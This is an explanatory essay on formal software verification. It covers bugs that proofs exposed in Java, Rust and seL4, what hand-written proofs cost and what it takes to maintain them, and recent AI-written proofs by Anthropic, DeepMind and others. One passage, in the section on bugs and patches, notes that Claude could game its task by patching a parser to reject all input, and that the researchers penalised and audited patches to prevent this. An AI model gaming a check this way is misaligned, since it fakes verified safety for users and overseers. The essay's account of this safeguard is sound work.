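bits.set(2147483647)
bits.set(999)
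bits.get(0, 1000)        should contain bit 999, but is empty
```

This is much easier to trigger than the LinkedList bug, because a program has to set only one bit. The whole row takes up 256 megabytes, which fits easily in an ordinary laptop's memory.

Tatman, Hiep and de Gouw (2024), in *Analysis and formal specification of OpenJDK's BitSet*, found the overflow bug and another bug in the valueOf methods while trying to write the specification. As with LinkedList, defining exactly what each method should do was enough to expose them. Users had reported similar overflows in BitSet before, and OpenJDK had fixed one that made its toString method throw an exception. The researchers could not verify the whole class because KeY had limited support for operations on individual bits.

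In April 2023, Tatman proposed a small fix to BitSet's `get` method. Alan Bateman, an OpenJDK developer, thought the class would probably have to forbid the highest position instead. Stuart Marks, another developer, wanted a broader review of how BitSet should treat that position. Tatman later set out both options, each with changes to the documentation. OpenJDK closed the proposal in December 2023 without adopting it.

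### A missing condition in Rust's locks

Rust is a programming language whose compiler is meant to rule out memory errors and data races. A data race occurs when two threads, parts of a program that run at the same time, use the same memory without coordination and at least one writes to it. Rust's standard library contains sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for the safety of operations the compiler can't check.

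In *RustBelt* (2018), Jung, Jourdan and colleagues translated important library types into a small model language and proved them safe in the proof assistant Rocq. While working on the proof for Mutex, a lock that lets one thread at a time use some data, Jung found a bug. A thread that takes the lock receives a guard object, through which it reaches the data. Rust allowed threads to share this guard even when the data was of a type that threads must not share. Two threads could then change the data at once, even in a program with no unsafe code of its own. Rust's developers fixed this in 2017 by letting threads share the guard only if they may share the data.

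A program could trigger this bug with as little data as a single number behind a lock. It went unnoticed because programs rarely share a guard between threads. In late 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation started a public effort to verify Rust's standard library, with rewards for completing set challenges. The effort focuses on memory safety, so most of its proofs don't show that a function computes the right result.

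### Kinds of bug and what triggers them

| Code | Kind of bug | Trigger | Would ordinary use reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimSort | broken invariant | tens of millions of objects in a special order | very unlikely |
| LinkedList | overflow | more than 2^31 − 1 items | only with very large memory |
| Quicksort comment | wrong documentation | some arrays with repeated values | yes, but the output is correct |
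| Hash map, insertion | broken invariant | a completely full map | very unlikely |
| Hash map, reserved space | overflow | an expected size above 1.4 billion | very unlikely |
| Hash map, loading | missing case | an altered file | no |
| BitSet | overflow | setting the highest possible bit | unlikely |
| Rust's lock guard | missing case | sharing the guard between threads | possible but unusual |

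Only the quicksort comment is false in everyday use, and it doesn't affect the result. Someone could reasonably object that the other bugs are too rare to matter, as Oracle did about LinkedList. Oracle argued that an attacker would need direct control over the number of items, and that billions of insertions would have to go unnoticed. The researchers answered that an attacker might be able to run code on a shared machine with a lot of memory. Hiep and colleagues also point to real attacks that used Java arrays of about 860 million elements.

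Oracle is probably right about most programs that use LinkedList. But rarity protects a program only against accidents. If a program picked bit positions at random, the chance that any one of them was 2,147,483,647 would be about one in two billion, but an attacker who can choose the position just has to enter that number. If the program then used `get` to read a range, it would find the range empty. Similarly, random damage to a saved hash map is unlikely to fill the slot that matters, but an attacker can fill it with a file editor. Neither the altered file nor the overflowing list is likely to occur by chance, but the altered file is a greater concern because it is much easier to make.

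### Proof attempts that found little

These cases don't show how often a proof would find a bug in a randomly chosen library, because researchers tend to choose complicated code, and papers that report a bug are easier to publish and attract more readers. Much of the Java evidence also comes from overlapping teams using the same tool. De Gouw, for example, worked on the TimSort, LinkedList and BitSet studies.

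Some attempts that found no serious bug were published too. *Experience Report on Formally Verifying Parts of OpenJDK's API with KeY* (Knüppel, Thüm and colleagues, 2018) describes one. The team specified 21 methods from three Java classes, including the widely used ArrayList, and KeY verified 71% of them automatically. Most of the failures came from difficulties with the specifications or the tool, such as how KeY handled the method that compares two objects. The team reported no crash like TimSort's, but they did find documentation that didn't match the code, including the rule for what the `size` method should return when a collection is too large to count.

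Proofs have also found only a small share of the known bugs in these libraries. Hiep and colleagues counted 877 bug reports for Java's collections in OpenJDK's tracker. Published attempts probably end in a bug or a finished proof more often than attempts in general do, because a team has much less to write about when its prover gets stuck and it can't tell whether the code or the specification is wrong.

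## What did verification cost when people wrote the proofs?

The work behind a hand-written proof consists of finding the specification, writing the proof, extending the tools, and repairing the proof when something changes. The TimSort researchers recorded their effort in enough detail to separate most of these. The developers of seL4, a verified operating system kernel, have reported on all four over more than a decade.

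### Three months, then a week

De Gouw and colleagues spent about three person-months on the specifications and first proofs for TimSort, not counting the merging methods, mergeLo and mergeHi. The remaining code is about 325 lines of Java, so each line took roughly a fifth of a working day. They spent much of that time finding the specification. They wrote a contract, tried to prove it, got stuck, worked out what was missing and tried again. Each correction took a lot of work because KeY could replay an old proof but couldn't adapt it. If the replay failed at some step, they lost everything after it in that branch of the proof, including the steps they had chosen by hand.

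The researchers later had to redo all these proofs because KeY's developers had changed some of its reasoning rules and the old proofs no longer loaded. This time the work took about a week. They attribute the faster pace mainly to having settled specifications and to KeY's new ability to combine paths, which made the proofs 39% smaller on average. The team's experience proving the same methods probably also helped.

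Combining paths saves so much work because each "if" can double the number of paths, so ten in a row can produce 1,024. If x is 3 on one path and 5 on the other, KeY now combines the two and continues with a single value for x, "3 if the condition was true, otherwise 5". The week doesn't include the time it took to build this feature, but later users of KeY don't have to build it again.

### Two proofs of almost the same code

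The methods mergeLo and mergeHi are mirror images. One merges two runs from left to right and the other from right to left. Different teams verified them, mostly independently, which makes them a small natural experiment:

| | mergeHi | mergeLo |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | 2.5 person-days | about 30 person-days |
| Proof steps | 460,409 | 1,455,918 |
| Steps chosen by a person | 3,312 | 20,204 |

The mergeHi team prepared each goal before letting KeY search. They hid formulas that didn't matter, split the goal into cases and supplied useful values early. When the search went in a bad direction, they cut the proof back to an earlier step and started again from there. The mergeLo team relied more on the automatic search, which derived many irrelevant equations that they then had to clear away.

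Strategy may not explain the whole difference, because the teams could also have differed in skill. The mergeHi team also verified Android's repair of mergeCollapse in about a third of the steps that the mergeLo team needed for the researchers' own repair, although Android's specification was slightly more complicated. De Gouw and colleagues attribute such gaps to both experience and the decisions people make during a proof. A manager who knew only the length of the code could not have predicted a twelvefold difference.

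KeY automatically applied about 99% of the nearly three million steps in the TimSort proofs, leaving 28,791 for people. The steps are tiny, and an automatic one takes almost no time, whereas a person has to read a long goal and understand why the search has stalled before choosing what to do. Most of the manual steps only hid or simplified formulas, but 5–10% of them, or roughly 1,400 to 2,900, needed some ingenuity, such as inventing an intermediate lemma. These counts cover only the finished proofs, so they leave out the work on failed attempts.

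### What the seL4 team proved

seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It separates programs from one another, passes messages between them and controls what each may access. Everything else, including device drivers and file systems, runs outside it.

The team finished its main proof in 2009, using the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof establishes functional correctness, which means that the specification allows everything the C code can do. It connects three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification that defines what each operation does, a more detailed one that defines how, and the C code itself. The team proved that every step the C code can take has a matching step in the detailed specification, and that every step there has a matching step in the abstract one. If the proof's assumptions about the hardware and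 other unverified parts hold, the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or reads through an invalid pointer.

*Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built seL4, puts the kernel at 8,700 lines of C and its proof at 200,000 lines. The proof took about 20 person-years. Kleppmann calculates that each line of code required 23 lines of proof and half a person-day. But the proof covers only 7,500 of those lines because it leaves out the code that starts the kernel, so the ratio for verified code is closer to 27 to 1. The developers of the verification language Dafny put the ratio at about 8 to 1 for CompCert, a verified C compiler.

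The 20 person-years divide up as follows:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Writing the two specifications | 0.6 |
| General tools and libraries | 9 |
| Proving that the detailed specification matches the abstract one | 8 |
| Proving that the C code matches the detailed specification | 3 |

Designing and programming the kernel took another 2.2 person-years. Excluding work on the general tools, the proof took about a quarter of a person-day per line, half of Kleppmann's figure. Trustworthy Systems counts about 25 person-years for the whole project and estimates that the group would need fewer than 10 to do it again.

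The table understates the work of specification, because about 80% of the eight person-years in its third row went into invariants. The team needed more than 150 of them. One is that if object x refers to object y, the kernel can find x by starting from y. The kernel relies on this when it deletes y, because it has to clear every remaining reference to y. The team couldn't copy such facts from a manual, so much of the proof effort, as with TimSort, went into discovering what was true of the code.

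### Bugs found on the way

Trustworthy Systems counts 160 bugs in the C code. Testing and student projects found 16 before the C proof began in earnest, and the proof work found the other 144. The early testing was light, so these counts don't fairly compare the two methods. Most of the 144 were ordinary slips such as typing errors and misread specifications, though many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. In one case, the interrupt controller returned 0xFF to signal that no interrupt was waiting, but one part of the code checked for zero.

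The team had found the deeper mistakes earlier, when it compared the two specifications. This led to about 500 changes, roughly half of them to correct errors in the design or its algorithms. Some operations failed to check input from user programs, and others broke an invariant halfway through.

The team then proved the security properties of integrity (a program can't change data without permission) and confidentiality (it can't learn information without permission). Integrity took 7.4 person-months, about a tenth of what the team estimates a direct proof about the C code would have taken. They could work with the much simpler abstract specification because the earlier proof ensures that the result also holds for the code. Confidentiality took 40.7 person-months, nearly half of which went into removing choices that the specification had left open and updating the existing proofs to match.

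### Keeping the proof up to date

A change to the code can invalidate a proof even if the new code is correct. The seL4 team reported what several changes cost:

| Change | Programming | Updating the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Small local optimisation | about 1 day | 2–3 days |
| New call combining existing calls | 1 day | less than a quarter of a person-month |
| Reply capabilities | less than 5% of the code | about 1 person-year |
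| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |

Reply capabilities show why the number of changed lines is a poor guide to how much proof work a change requires. A capability is a token that gives a program access to something, and a reply capability lets whoever receives a message answer it once. The kernel creates the token when the message arrives and deletes it after use. Before reply capabilities were added, the kernel created and deleted capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, on which many invariants depended. Some of those conditions did not hold in the new code, so the team had to revise invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel.

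TimSort provides a smaller example. Java can sort part of an array, but it bases the size of TimSort's stack on the length of the whole array, which wastes memory. Passing in the length of the part would be an easy fix, but it would break the class invariant, a condition that every method must preserve and that the proofs depend on. De Gouw and colleagues recommended the change but left the new proof for later. Android's repair of mergeCollapse was much easier to accommodate because it kept the method's contract, so the proofs of all the other methods remained valid.

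Gerwin Klein (2015), a member of the seL4 team, wrote on the project's mailing list that updating the proofs was significant but sustainable work. Klein called predicting how much work an update would take "a bit of a black art", because a change to something central can invalidate much of the proof. Anyone who wanted a verified feature outside the team's own plans had to bring funding. Experimental features could stay unverified on a separate branch until they were ready.

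Klein and Kolanski (2021) report in *Proof Robustness in the seL4 verification* that the proof had grown to a million lines by 2021. Much of the growth came from new security properties and additional processor types, so it doesn't reflect repair work alone. They list new features, faster code, new properties and updates to the proof assistant as reasons for changing proofs, but not bug fixes in the verified code. The team has a server recheck the proofs when code changes, and tries to write proofs that don't depend on details likely to change. Klein and Kolanski still describe high assurance as slow and "not cheap", but they consider it commercially viable and have founded a company, Proofcraft, to do it.

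New versions of the kernel can go a long time without proofs. The team completed its first confidentiality proof in 2012, for a 32-bit Arm processor. The seL4 Foundation, which oversees the project, announced the equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm in 2026. An earlier foundation announcement, *Progress on MCS verification thanks to XCalibyte donation*, concerned a variant meant to become the default kernel. A donation had paid for the framework of its code proof, covering about 500 C functions, and the foundation was looking for money to finish the proof.

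### When a proof is the cheaper option

Some customers already pay for costly security certification. Trustworthy Systems cites an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for the second-highest level of the Common Criteria, an international certification standard. At that rate, certifying seL4 would cost $8.7 million and give less assurance than the proof. The seL4 team puts its cost at $362 per line, including the design of the kernel. The comparison is rough because it sets one team's accounts against a rule of thumb.

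*Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) agrees that the proof cost less than full certification, but puts its cost at about five times that of good ordinary engineering. Most software never goes through such certification. Kleppmann argues that for most systems the bugs cost less than the proofs that would remove them, partly because the costs of bugs fall on users rather than developers.

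A proof costs less per system when many systems share the verified part. Klein and colleagues describe how Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, used seL4 to separate its critical software from an ordinary Linux system, so nobody had to verify Linux. Professional attackers with full control of the Linux part couldn't break out of it or disrupt the rest, although they had successfully attacked the programme's original test vehicles.

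Verification can also make code faster, because a programmer can remove a check once an invariant shows that it always succeeds. In one case, the seL4 team used its invariants to shrink an optimisation from about 20 lines to one. But verification at first slowed the team's fast route for passing messages, which had taken 224 processor cycles. While verifying it, they found mistakes in rare cases, and the extra checks raised the time to 259 cycles. Further optimisation brought the verified version down to 227. A comparable kernel with hand-written assembly code took 206.

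### Code size and rate of change

Klein and colleagues found in the seL4 records that the length of a specification grew in proportion to the length of the code, and effort grew in proportion to the length of the proof. But the length of a proof grew with the square of the size of the statement it proved. If that pattern holds for whole programs, doubling the specification quadruples the work. They are cautious about this because the three studies behind these findings measured different things. In a wider collection of about 200 proof projects, only about 50 fitted the square law well, though software proofs were prominent among those 50.

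Under the square law, splitting a program into independent parts would reduce the proof effort. A specification of size n takes effort proportional to n² as a single piece, but k equal parts take k × (n/k)², or n²/k. Ten parts would take a tenth of the effort. The real reduction would be smaller because the parts need contracts with one another, and seL4's functions are too closely connected to divide this way.

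The work needed to specify and prove code depends mainly on how much code there is and how complicated its behaviour is. Building the tools is closer to a one-time effort, though a new language or an unfamiliar kind of code can require more tool work. The work of repairing proofs depends on how often the code changes and how many invariants each change affects.

For AI code that developers rewrite every week, repairing the proofs would soon become the largest part of the work. At seL4's rates, one small, independent feature a week could occupy a proof engineer nearly full time. If each weekly rewrite disturbed the invariants as much as reply capabilities did, the proof would need about 52 person-years every year. Hand-written proofs therefore poorly suit fast-changing training code, unless they cover only a few properties that survive the rewrites. They work much better for small components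 with stable contracts, such as the kernel beneath a sandbox or the code that decides whether an agent may perform an action.

Even there, an urgent change may be ready before its proof. Until the proof is repaired, the operators of an oversight system would have to choose between an old version with a proof and a new one without. AI-written proofs could shorten that wait.

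## What changes when AI writes the proofs?

Specialists took months or years to write a proof by hand, so few programs had one. In October 2026, Anthropic published proofs about more than a hundred libraries, all written by AI agents. In November, Google DeepMind published a proof, completed in four weeks, about the encryption code behind the messaging app Signal. A program called a kernel checks the proofs, but people still have to read the theorems, and the projects got their theorems in very different ways.

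### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the startup Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes open-source software.

To fuzz a library, somebody first writes a harness, a short program that takes a string of bytes from the fuzzer and uses it to call the library. A harness for an XML library might pass the bytes to the parser as if they were an XML document. Anthropic and Theorem reused these harnesses as specifications. For each harness, the theorem is that no input within a size limit makes it crash.

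Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, explain the procedure. The pipeline compiles the library and its harness into a single program for RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set. For C and C++ code, it adds sanitizers, which are extra checks that make the program crash at once when it misuses memory. It combines the result with Theorem's mathematical models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem automatically. Claude writes a proof in Rocq, and Rocq's kernel checks it. In outline, the theorem is:

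```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
for every response of the modelled operating system,
for every memory layout in the model:
    the program ends normally,
    with no memory error and no failed assertion
```

An assertion is a check a programmer writes into the code. Some harnesses compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. The theorem then also guarantees that the round trip works, which is part of functional correctness. Without such assertions, the theorem is close to what de Gouw and colleagues proved about TimSort, that the code finishes without an exception.

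The 64 MB limit applies to the size of the input, not to the numbers in it, so the theorem would cover a bug like the one in BitSet, which needs only one very large number. It would not cover the crash in binary search if the array itself were the input, because that array had 1.1 billion bytes. The limit is a setting, so the pipeline can generate a theorem with a higher one, but then Claude has to write the proof again.

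Claude completed proofs for 239 harnesses. Lim and colleagues put a typical proof at about 600,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's original proof, although it establishes a much weaker property. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the research, gives a total of 180 million lines of proof. It also gives about 18,000 machine instructions for the kind of program such a proof covers, or about 33 lines of proof per instruction.

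### Bugs and patches

The proof work exposed hundreds of bugs. OpenNET reports one in libexpat, an XML parser, where certain inputs make the program write past the end of a block of memory (a buffer overflow). Other bugs appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes. Fuzzing is unlikely to find those because fuzzers mostly try short inputs, which run faster.

When Claude finds a real bug, it patches the library, the pipeline generates a new theorem for the patched program, and Claude proves it. Claude could easily cheat by patching a parser to reject every document, because such a parser never crashes. Anthropic and Theorem therefore penalised patches, gave extra credit for proving which inputs a patch affects, and logged and audited every patch. The theorem covers only the patched library, so it provides no guarantee for anyone still running the old version.

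Two other experiments proved more than the absence of crashes. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the zlib compression library follows its published standard. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the Python language and proved that the interpreter matched a formal description of Python's behaviour. That description reflected Claude's understanding of Python, which might be wrong, so the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs through both the new interpreter and the usual one. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and the roughly 850 differences were known edge cases.

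### The calls that a harness never makes

Lim and colleagues object to using fuzz harnesses as specifications. A harness usually makes one fixed sequence of calls, and the proof covers only that sequence. They illustrate this with a small made-up library that reads a stream of bytes in pieces:

```
open:       pos = 0;  cap = length of the stream
read(len):  if pos >= cap:  return 0
            if len > cap:  len = cap          (should be cap - pos)
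            copy len bytes, starting at pos
            pos = pos + len
```

Its harness opens the stream, reads once and closes it. At the first read, pos is 0, so cap and cap − pos are equal and the mistake has no effect. A proof that this harness never crashes would be correct. But if another program reads a 64-byte stream 40 bytes at a time, the second read starts at position 40 and copies 40 bytes when only 24 are left, running 16 bytes past the end.

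They propose a different kind of harness, which treats its input as a list of calls and carries out only those that the library's rules allow. It would reach the bug by making two reads in a row. A proof about it would cover every program that uses the library properly. The group used AI agents to write such harnesses for 29 libraries, checked them by hand and published them as challenges. Proofs about these harnesses will be harder, because the prover has to reason about call sequences of any length and about the state the library keeps between calls.

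The objection is sound, but how much it matters depends on the library. If a parser takes a whole document in a single call, a simple harness already covers the input an attacker controls. But the same harness misses most of what can go wrong in a library that keeps files, connections or permissions open across many calls. A component that tracks an AI agent's permissions would be that second kind of library.

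The theorems are also about RISC-V programs that contain all their library code, whereas most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and load the shared code separately. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) quotes a passage in which Anthropic acknowledges this. A mistake in the C source will usually appear in both versions, so the RISC-V proof is good evidence about the x86 program but does not prove it correct.

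Leip's team, at two security firms, is trying to close that gap, and its instruction counts show why Anthropic and Theorem started with RISC-V. The function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions in the RISC-V version of one standard C library, but 316 in the x86 version of another, more common one. The team began in mid-September 2026 and had a proof about one complete x86 program by the end of October. The proof assumes, among other things, the exact processor in the team's test machine.

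### Signal's encryption code

DeepMind chose a narrower target and a much stronger theorem. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report proofs about libsignal, the reference implementation of the protocol that Signal uses to encrypt messages. They prove four properties:

- Handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper can't learn the key that two people agree on when they first connect.
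- Authentication: a message that appears to come from someone really does.
- Forward secrecy: stealing today's keys doesn't reveal earlier messages.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, the two phones can agree on new keys that the thief doesn't have.

Cryptographers have long proved such properties about protocols on paper, but a program can still break them by implementing the protocol wrongly. The DeepMind proofs connect the properties to the machine code that a 64-bit Arm processor runs. The researchers did not change libsignal's code, whereas the teams that verified TimSort and Java's quicksort had to change the code first.

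DeepMind's researchers first used AI models to translate Signal's security goals into Lean, and human experts reviewed every specification. Agents based on the Gemini model then wrote the proofs, which the system accepted only if Lean's kernel could check them against the approved specifications. Finally, other agents audited the result and marked the places where a person should look again. These places made up one percent of the codebase, according to a DeepMind figure quoted by Schneier (2026) in *Formal Verification of the Signal Protocol Using AI*.

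The proofs come to about 6.5 million lines. Nobody needs to read them as long as the proof checker's kernel is sound, but they depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model that people have to trust, and a mistake there could make the proofs worthless. Those 26,000 lines are about three times as long as seL4's C code, though the processor model can be reused for other programs.

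The researchers found no new vulnerabilities in Signal. This could mean that the code is good or that the specification is too weak to expose flaws, so they also tested the system on old bugs. They put two bugs that Signal had already fixed back into a separate copy of the code, and in both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure (Schock, 2026, *AlphaProof Code*). Such a proof is more informative than a failed attempt to prove the code secure. But two bugs are a small sample, and the researchers knew about both beforehand.

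The proof covers a small program that uses libsignal for conversations between two people. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (VPNLab editorial team, 2026) lists what the proof leaves out: group chats, the Android and iPhone apps, key generation, and side channels, such as how long a calculation takes. WhatsApp uses the same protocol, but the work did not cover its software. Someone who steals an unlocked phone can read the messages without breaking any of the four properties.

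### Bugs that a model's review missed

Anthropic and DeepMind describe their own systems. Category Labs, which develops the Monad blockchain, uses other companies' models and reports their failures. It began verifying Monad in early 2025, before AI agents were much help.

Its main case is a rule about fees. Monad's computers agree on the order of transactions before running them, so they have to use a balance that is a few blocks old to check whether a sender can pay the fee. To make this safe, the design reserves 10 coins in each account for fees. Category Labs wanted to prove that any transaction the network accepts can pay its fee when it runs. The whole chain halts if one can't.

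The first version of the rule checked only the balance of the transaction's sender. But some accounts let other people's transactions move their money, so Bob's transaction could empty Alice's account just before hers ran. Category Labs found this bug while formalizing the design, before anyone had written the code. In June 2026, it gave the same design document to Claude Opus 4.8 for review. The model missed the bug but found another, perhaps subtler one.

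A later bug was in the code itself. Monad runs transactions in parallel and records what each one reads, so that it can rerun a transaction if a value it read has changed. The new fee check read a balance without recording it properly, so it could use an outdated balance. This crashed one computer on Monad's test network. The proof did not cover the bug because it was about a model of the fee rule, and Category Labs had not yet proved that the code matched the model.

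Category Labs later used this bug to compare ways of prompting Opus 4.8:

| What the model received | What it was told to do | Result |
|---|---|---|
| the code and the design document | review them | missed the bug |
| a formal specification of the function | sketch a proof | gave a false proof |
| the same specification, in the same chat | look for a counterexample | found the bug |

The same company describes agents that spend days trying to prove a false statement, yet find a counterexample immediately when told to look for one. It now writes the specification first, asks the agents for counterexamples, fixes the design, and asks again before starting a proof. Finding a counterexample takes little effort, and a person can check one by hand.

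The third bug breaks a subtle rule of C++, which doesn't allow a program to reach one array by running off the end of another, even when the two are adjacent in memory. If a program does so, the compiler may produce anything. The faulty function needed to hash two adjacent 32-byte blocks, so it passed the address of the first and let the hash function read on into the second. Category Labs demonstrates the danger with a short program that stores 123 in the second of two adjacent arrays and then overwrites it with 0 by running off the end of the first. After optimization, the program returned 123, although the memory contained 0. The optimization relied on the program following the rule, and the compiler gave no warning that it didn't. Opus 4.8 also missed the bug in the real function, even though Category Labs had asked it to look for violations of this kind.

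These few trials used a model that Anthropic has since replaced, and newer models may do better. Opus 4.6 missed another bug in the fee design when it reviewed the document but found it when it attempted a proof. Three months later, Opus 4.8 found the same bug by review alone. Category Labs considers its sample too small for firm conclusions and can't rule out that its earlier chats were in the newer model's training data. Even as models improve, a precise statement will probably give them a better question to work on than a request to review the code.

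### When nobody reviews the specification

In some runs, the AI writes even the specification. *Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) describes a system from GitHub that studies a codebase, decides what to prove, writes the specifications in Lean and proves them, with almost no human labour. On three codebases, it produced more than 1,200 theorems and found real bugs in a drone's autopilot software. The number of theorems alone is a poor measure of how much was verified, since a theorem can be as trivial as "this function returns a list".

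In another run, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalize the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. The model worked in Lean and sometimes in TLA+, a language for describing systems with many parts that run at once. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs, including race conditions, where the result depends on which of two operations happens first.

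Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, welcome the bug fixes but argue that such a run can't show that the code is correct. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification, so they have an interest in the answer, but they also cite evidence from others. Their first point is that the proof is about the model's description of the code, so if the description leaves out an error path, the proof won't reveal the omission. In one benchmark, researchers asked Claude to describe Etcd, a database that uses the well-known Raft algorithm. Claude more or less reproduced the description in the original Raft paper. Its answer passed every check but had little to do with Etcd. Across the leading models, such descriptions scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for agreement with the real code.

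They also point out that the theorem may not mean what people wanted. In their example, from a benchmark of tools that translate mathematics into Lean, a tool received the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45. The tool translated the step but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof of the false statement. The same thing can happen with a program if no input meets its precondition.

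Neither point affects the 16 fixes, because a developer can confirm a bug by looking at the code or running it. A claim that no bugs remain would need much more evidence. Tolmach and Klaus recommend a mechanical translation from the code to the model, ideally with its own proof. It takes less work to run the program and the model on the same random inputs and compare the results, as Anthropic's researchers did with Python.

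### Which costs fell

Writing a proof now takes much less human time. Category Labs spent four person-weeks on its fee proof in July 2025 and estimates that the same proof would now take less than one. The second figure is only a guess, but DeepMind and Anthropic report larger savings. Part of the burden has moved to computing. Category Labs finds that its agents often need days for a proof, and Lim and colleagues list the price of generating proofs among the obstacles to routine use.

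AI also reduces work that used to look like specification. Most of the work on seL4's largest proof went into discovering invariants. An AI agent can now propose such invariants, and nobody has to review them because a wrong one makes the proof fail. A wrong top-level specification, however, won't necessarily make the proof fail. Anthropic and Theorem avoided writing one by reusing harnesses, but accepted a narrower guarantee. DeepMind paid experts to review every specification.

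Tools still need expert work before they can produce a first proof. Theorem had to model RISC-V and Linux, and DeepMind had to model Arm. This work may be getting faster too, since Leip's team, with AI help, took about six weeks to get a first x86 result from scratch. Each model of a processor or operating system can also be reused for many programs.

There is less evidence about repairing proofs, which would be most of the work for code that changes every week. When Category Labs changed its fee design, OpenAI's Codex updated the old model and proved it again with almost no help. But the company's proof about running transactions in parallel still describes a simplified version of the code from February 2025, and the company is still updating it. Proofs about machine code are harder to maintain because a new compiler version can change the instructions even when the source code stays the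 same.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should name the properties they have proved instead of calling software "formally verified". This matters more now that an AI agent can prove a pointless theorem overnight. Readers could once assume that a team that had spent years on a proof had chosen a worthwhile theorem, and that reviewers had examined it.

For Anthropic's proofs, a person therefore has to read the harness, the definition of a crash, the models of the processor and Linux, and any patches. For DeepMind's, a person has to read the 26,000 trusted lines and the program that calls libsignal. Category Labs advises engineers to learn enough Rocq or Lean to judge whether a theorem states the right thing, which takes much less skill than writing the proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me), which describes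 fuzzing a verified compression library, shows that even a good theorem depends on the layers beneath it.

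## Which properties can be proved, and which resist proof?

Some properties of programs are much harder to prove than others. The rough order, from easiest to hardest, is no crashes or memory errors, bounds on resources, round trips, equivalence to a simple reference, full functional correctness, secrecy and isolation, the behaviour of concurrent and distributed systems, and timing. For harder properties, the specification has to describe more of what the program is for, and the mathematical model has to include more of the machine and whatever else is running on it. But even the absence of crashes can be hard to prove when it depends on a deep invariant, as it did in TimSort, where just ruling out exceptions took months.

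### From crashes to a trusted reference

Crashes and memory errors are mistakes in almost any program, so people can rule them out without knowing what the program is for. *AutoSOUP* (2026) defines memory safety by three conditions: every access must refer to memory that the program has properly allocated, stay within the bounds of the intended object, and happen during that object's lifetime. These conditions are the same for an XML parser and a video player. Bounded model checking can check them automatically by exploring every execution within a fixed bound, such as ten passes through each loop. This takes less expertise than a full proof, but it would miss a bug that first appears on the eleventh pass.

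Other bugs are bugs only because the program is supposed to do something else. For example, a shop's software that applies a discount twice doesn't crash or misuse memory. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) describes such logic bugs as conflicts with a program's implicit rules, and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. A proof can catch a logic bug only after somebody writes down the rule it breaks.

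Bounds on resources come next, because a memory-safe program can still use up all the memory or run for a week. Proving a bound requires counting across the whole run, and TimSort's developers and analysts got such a count wrong three times. Time is harder to bound than memory because the duration of an instruction depends on the processor. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014), by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, includes an analysis of the worst-case running time of the seL4 kernel's machine code.

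A round trip is the simplest property on the list that concerns results. For a compression library, it is:

```
decompress(compress(x)) = x     for all x
```

The theorem that decompressing a compressed file returns the original fits on one line because it doesn't need to describe the compressed format, though the proof has to follow the data through that format. A library that merely copies each file would also satisfy the theorem. Nor does the theorem cover files that `compress` never produced, such as those an attacker wrote by hand, so `decompress` still needs a separate proof that it can't crash.

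A stronger kind of theorem states that fast code behaves the same way as a slow, simple program that people already trust. The simple program serves as the specification, so nobody has to describe the right answer separately. Cryptography suits this approach because standards give clean algorithms, while the code that ships is full of bit manipulation and processor-specific instructions. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* points out that this code rarely looks like the standard algorithms. Translation between programming languages suits the approach too. Theorem Labs' *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes source code in Rocq and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. The weakness is that a faithful translation keeps any bugs in the original.

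Without a reference, somebody has to define the correct result. This takes a long document for a kernel but only a few lines for sorting, even when the sorting code is very complicated.

### A complete proof of a fast sorter

Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (*Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, 2024) used KeY to verify ips4o (in-place super scalar sample sort), one of the fastest general-purpose sorting algorithms. It divides an array into as many as 256 buckets at a time, where quicksort divides it into two or three parts. It picks sample elements as bucket boundaries, groups the array into blocks that each belong to one bucket, moves the blocks into place, and cleans up the elements that spill over the bucket edges. It then sorts each bucket the same way, using insertion sort for small ones.

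The team's contract for the whole sorter is, in words:

```
requires:  the array has at most 2^31 - 256 elements
ensures:   it is a permutation of what it was before
ensures:   each element is at most as large as the next
changes:   nothing except the elements of this array
```

They also proved that the sorter always finishes, throws no exception and never overflows an integer. They assumed that the program doesn't run out of memory or stack space. This is reasonable, because the algorithm needs little extra memory and its recursion depth grows only logarithmically with the array's length.

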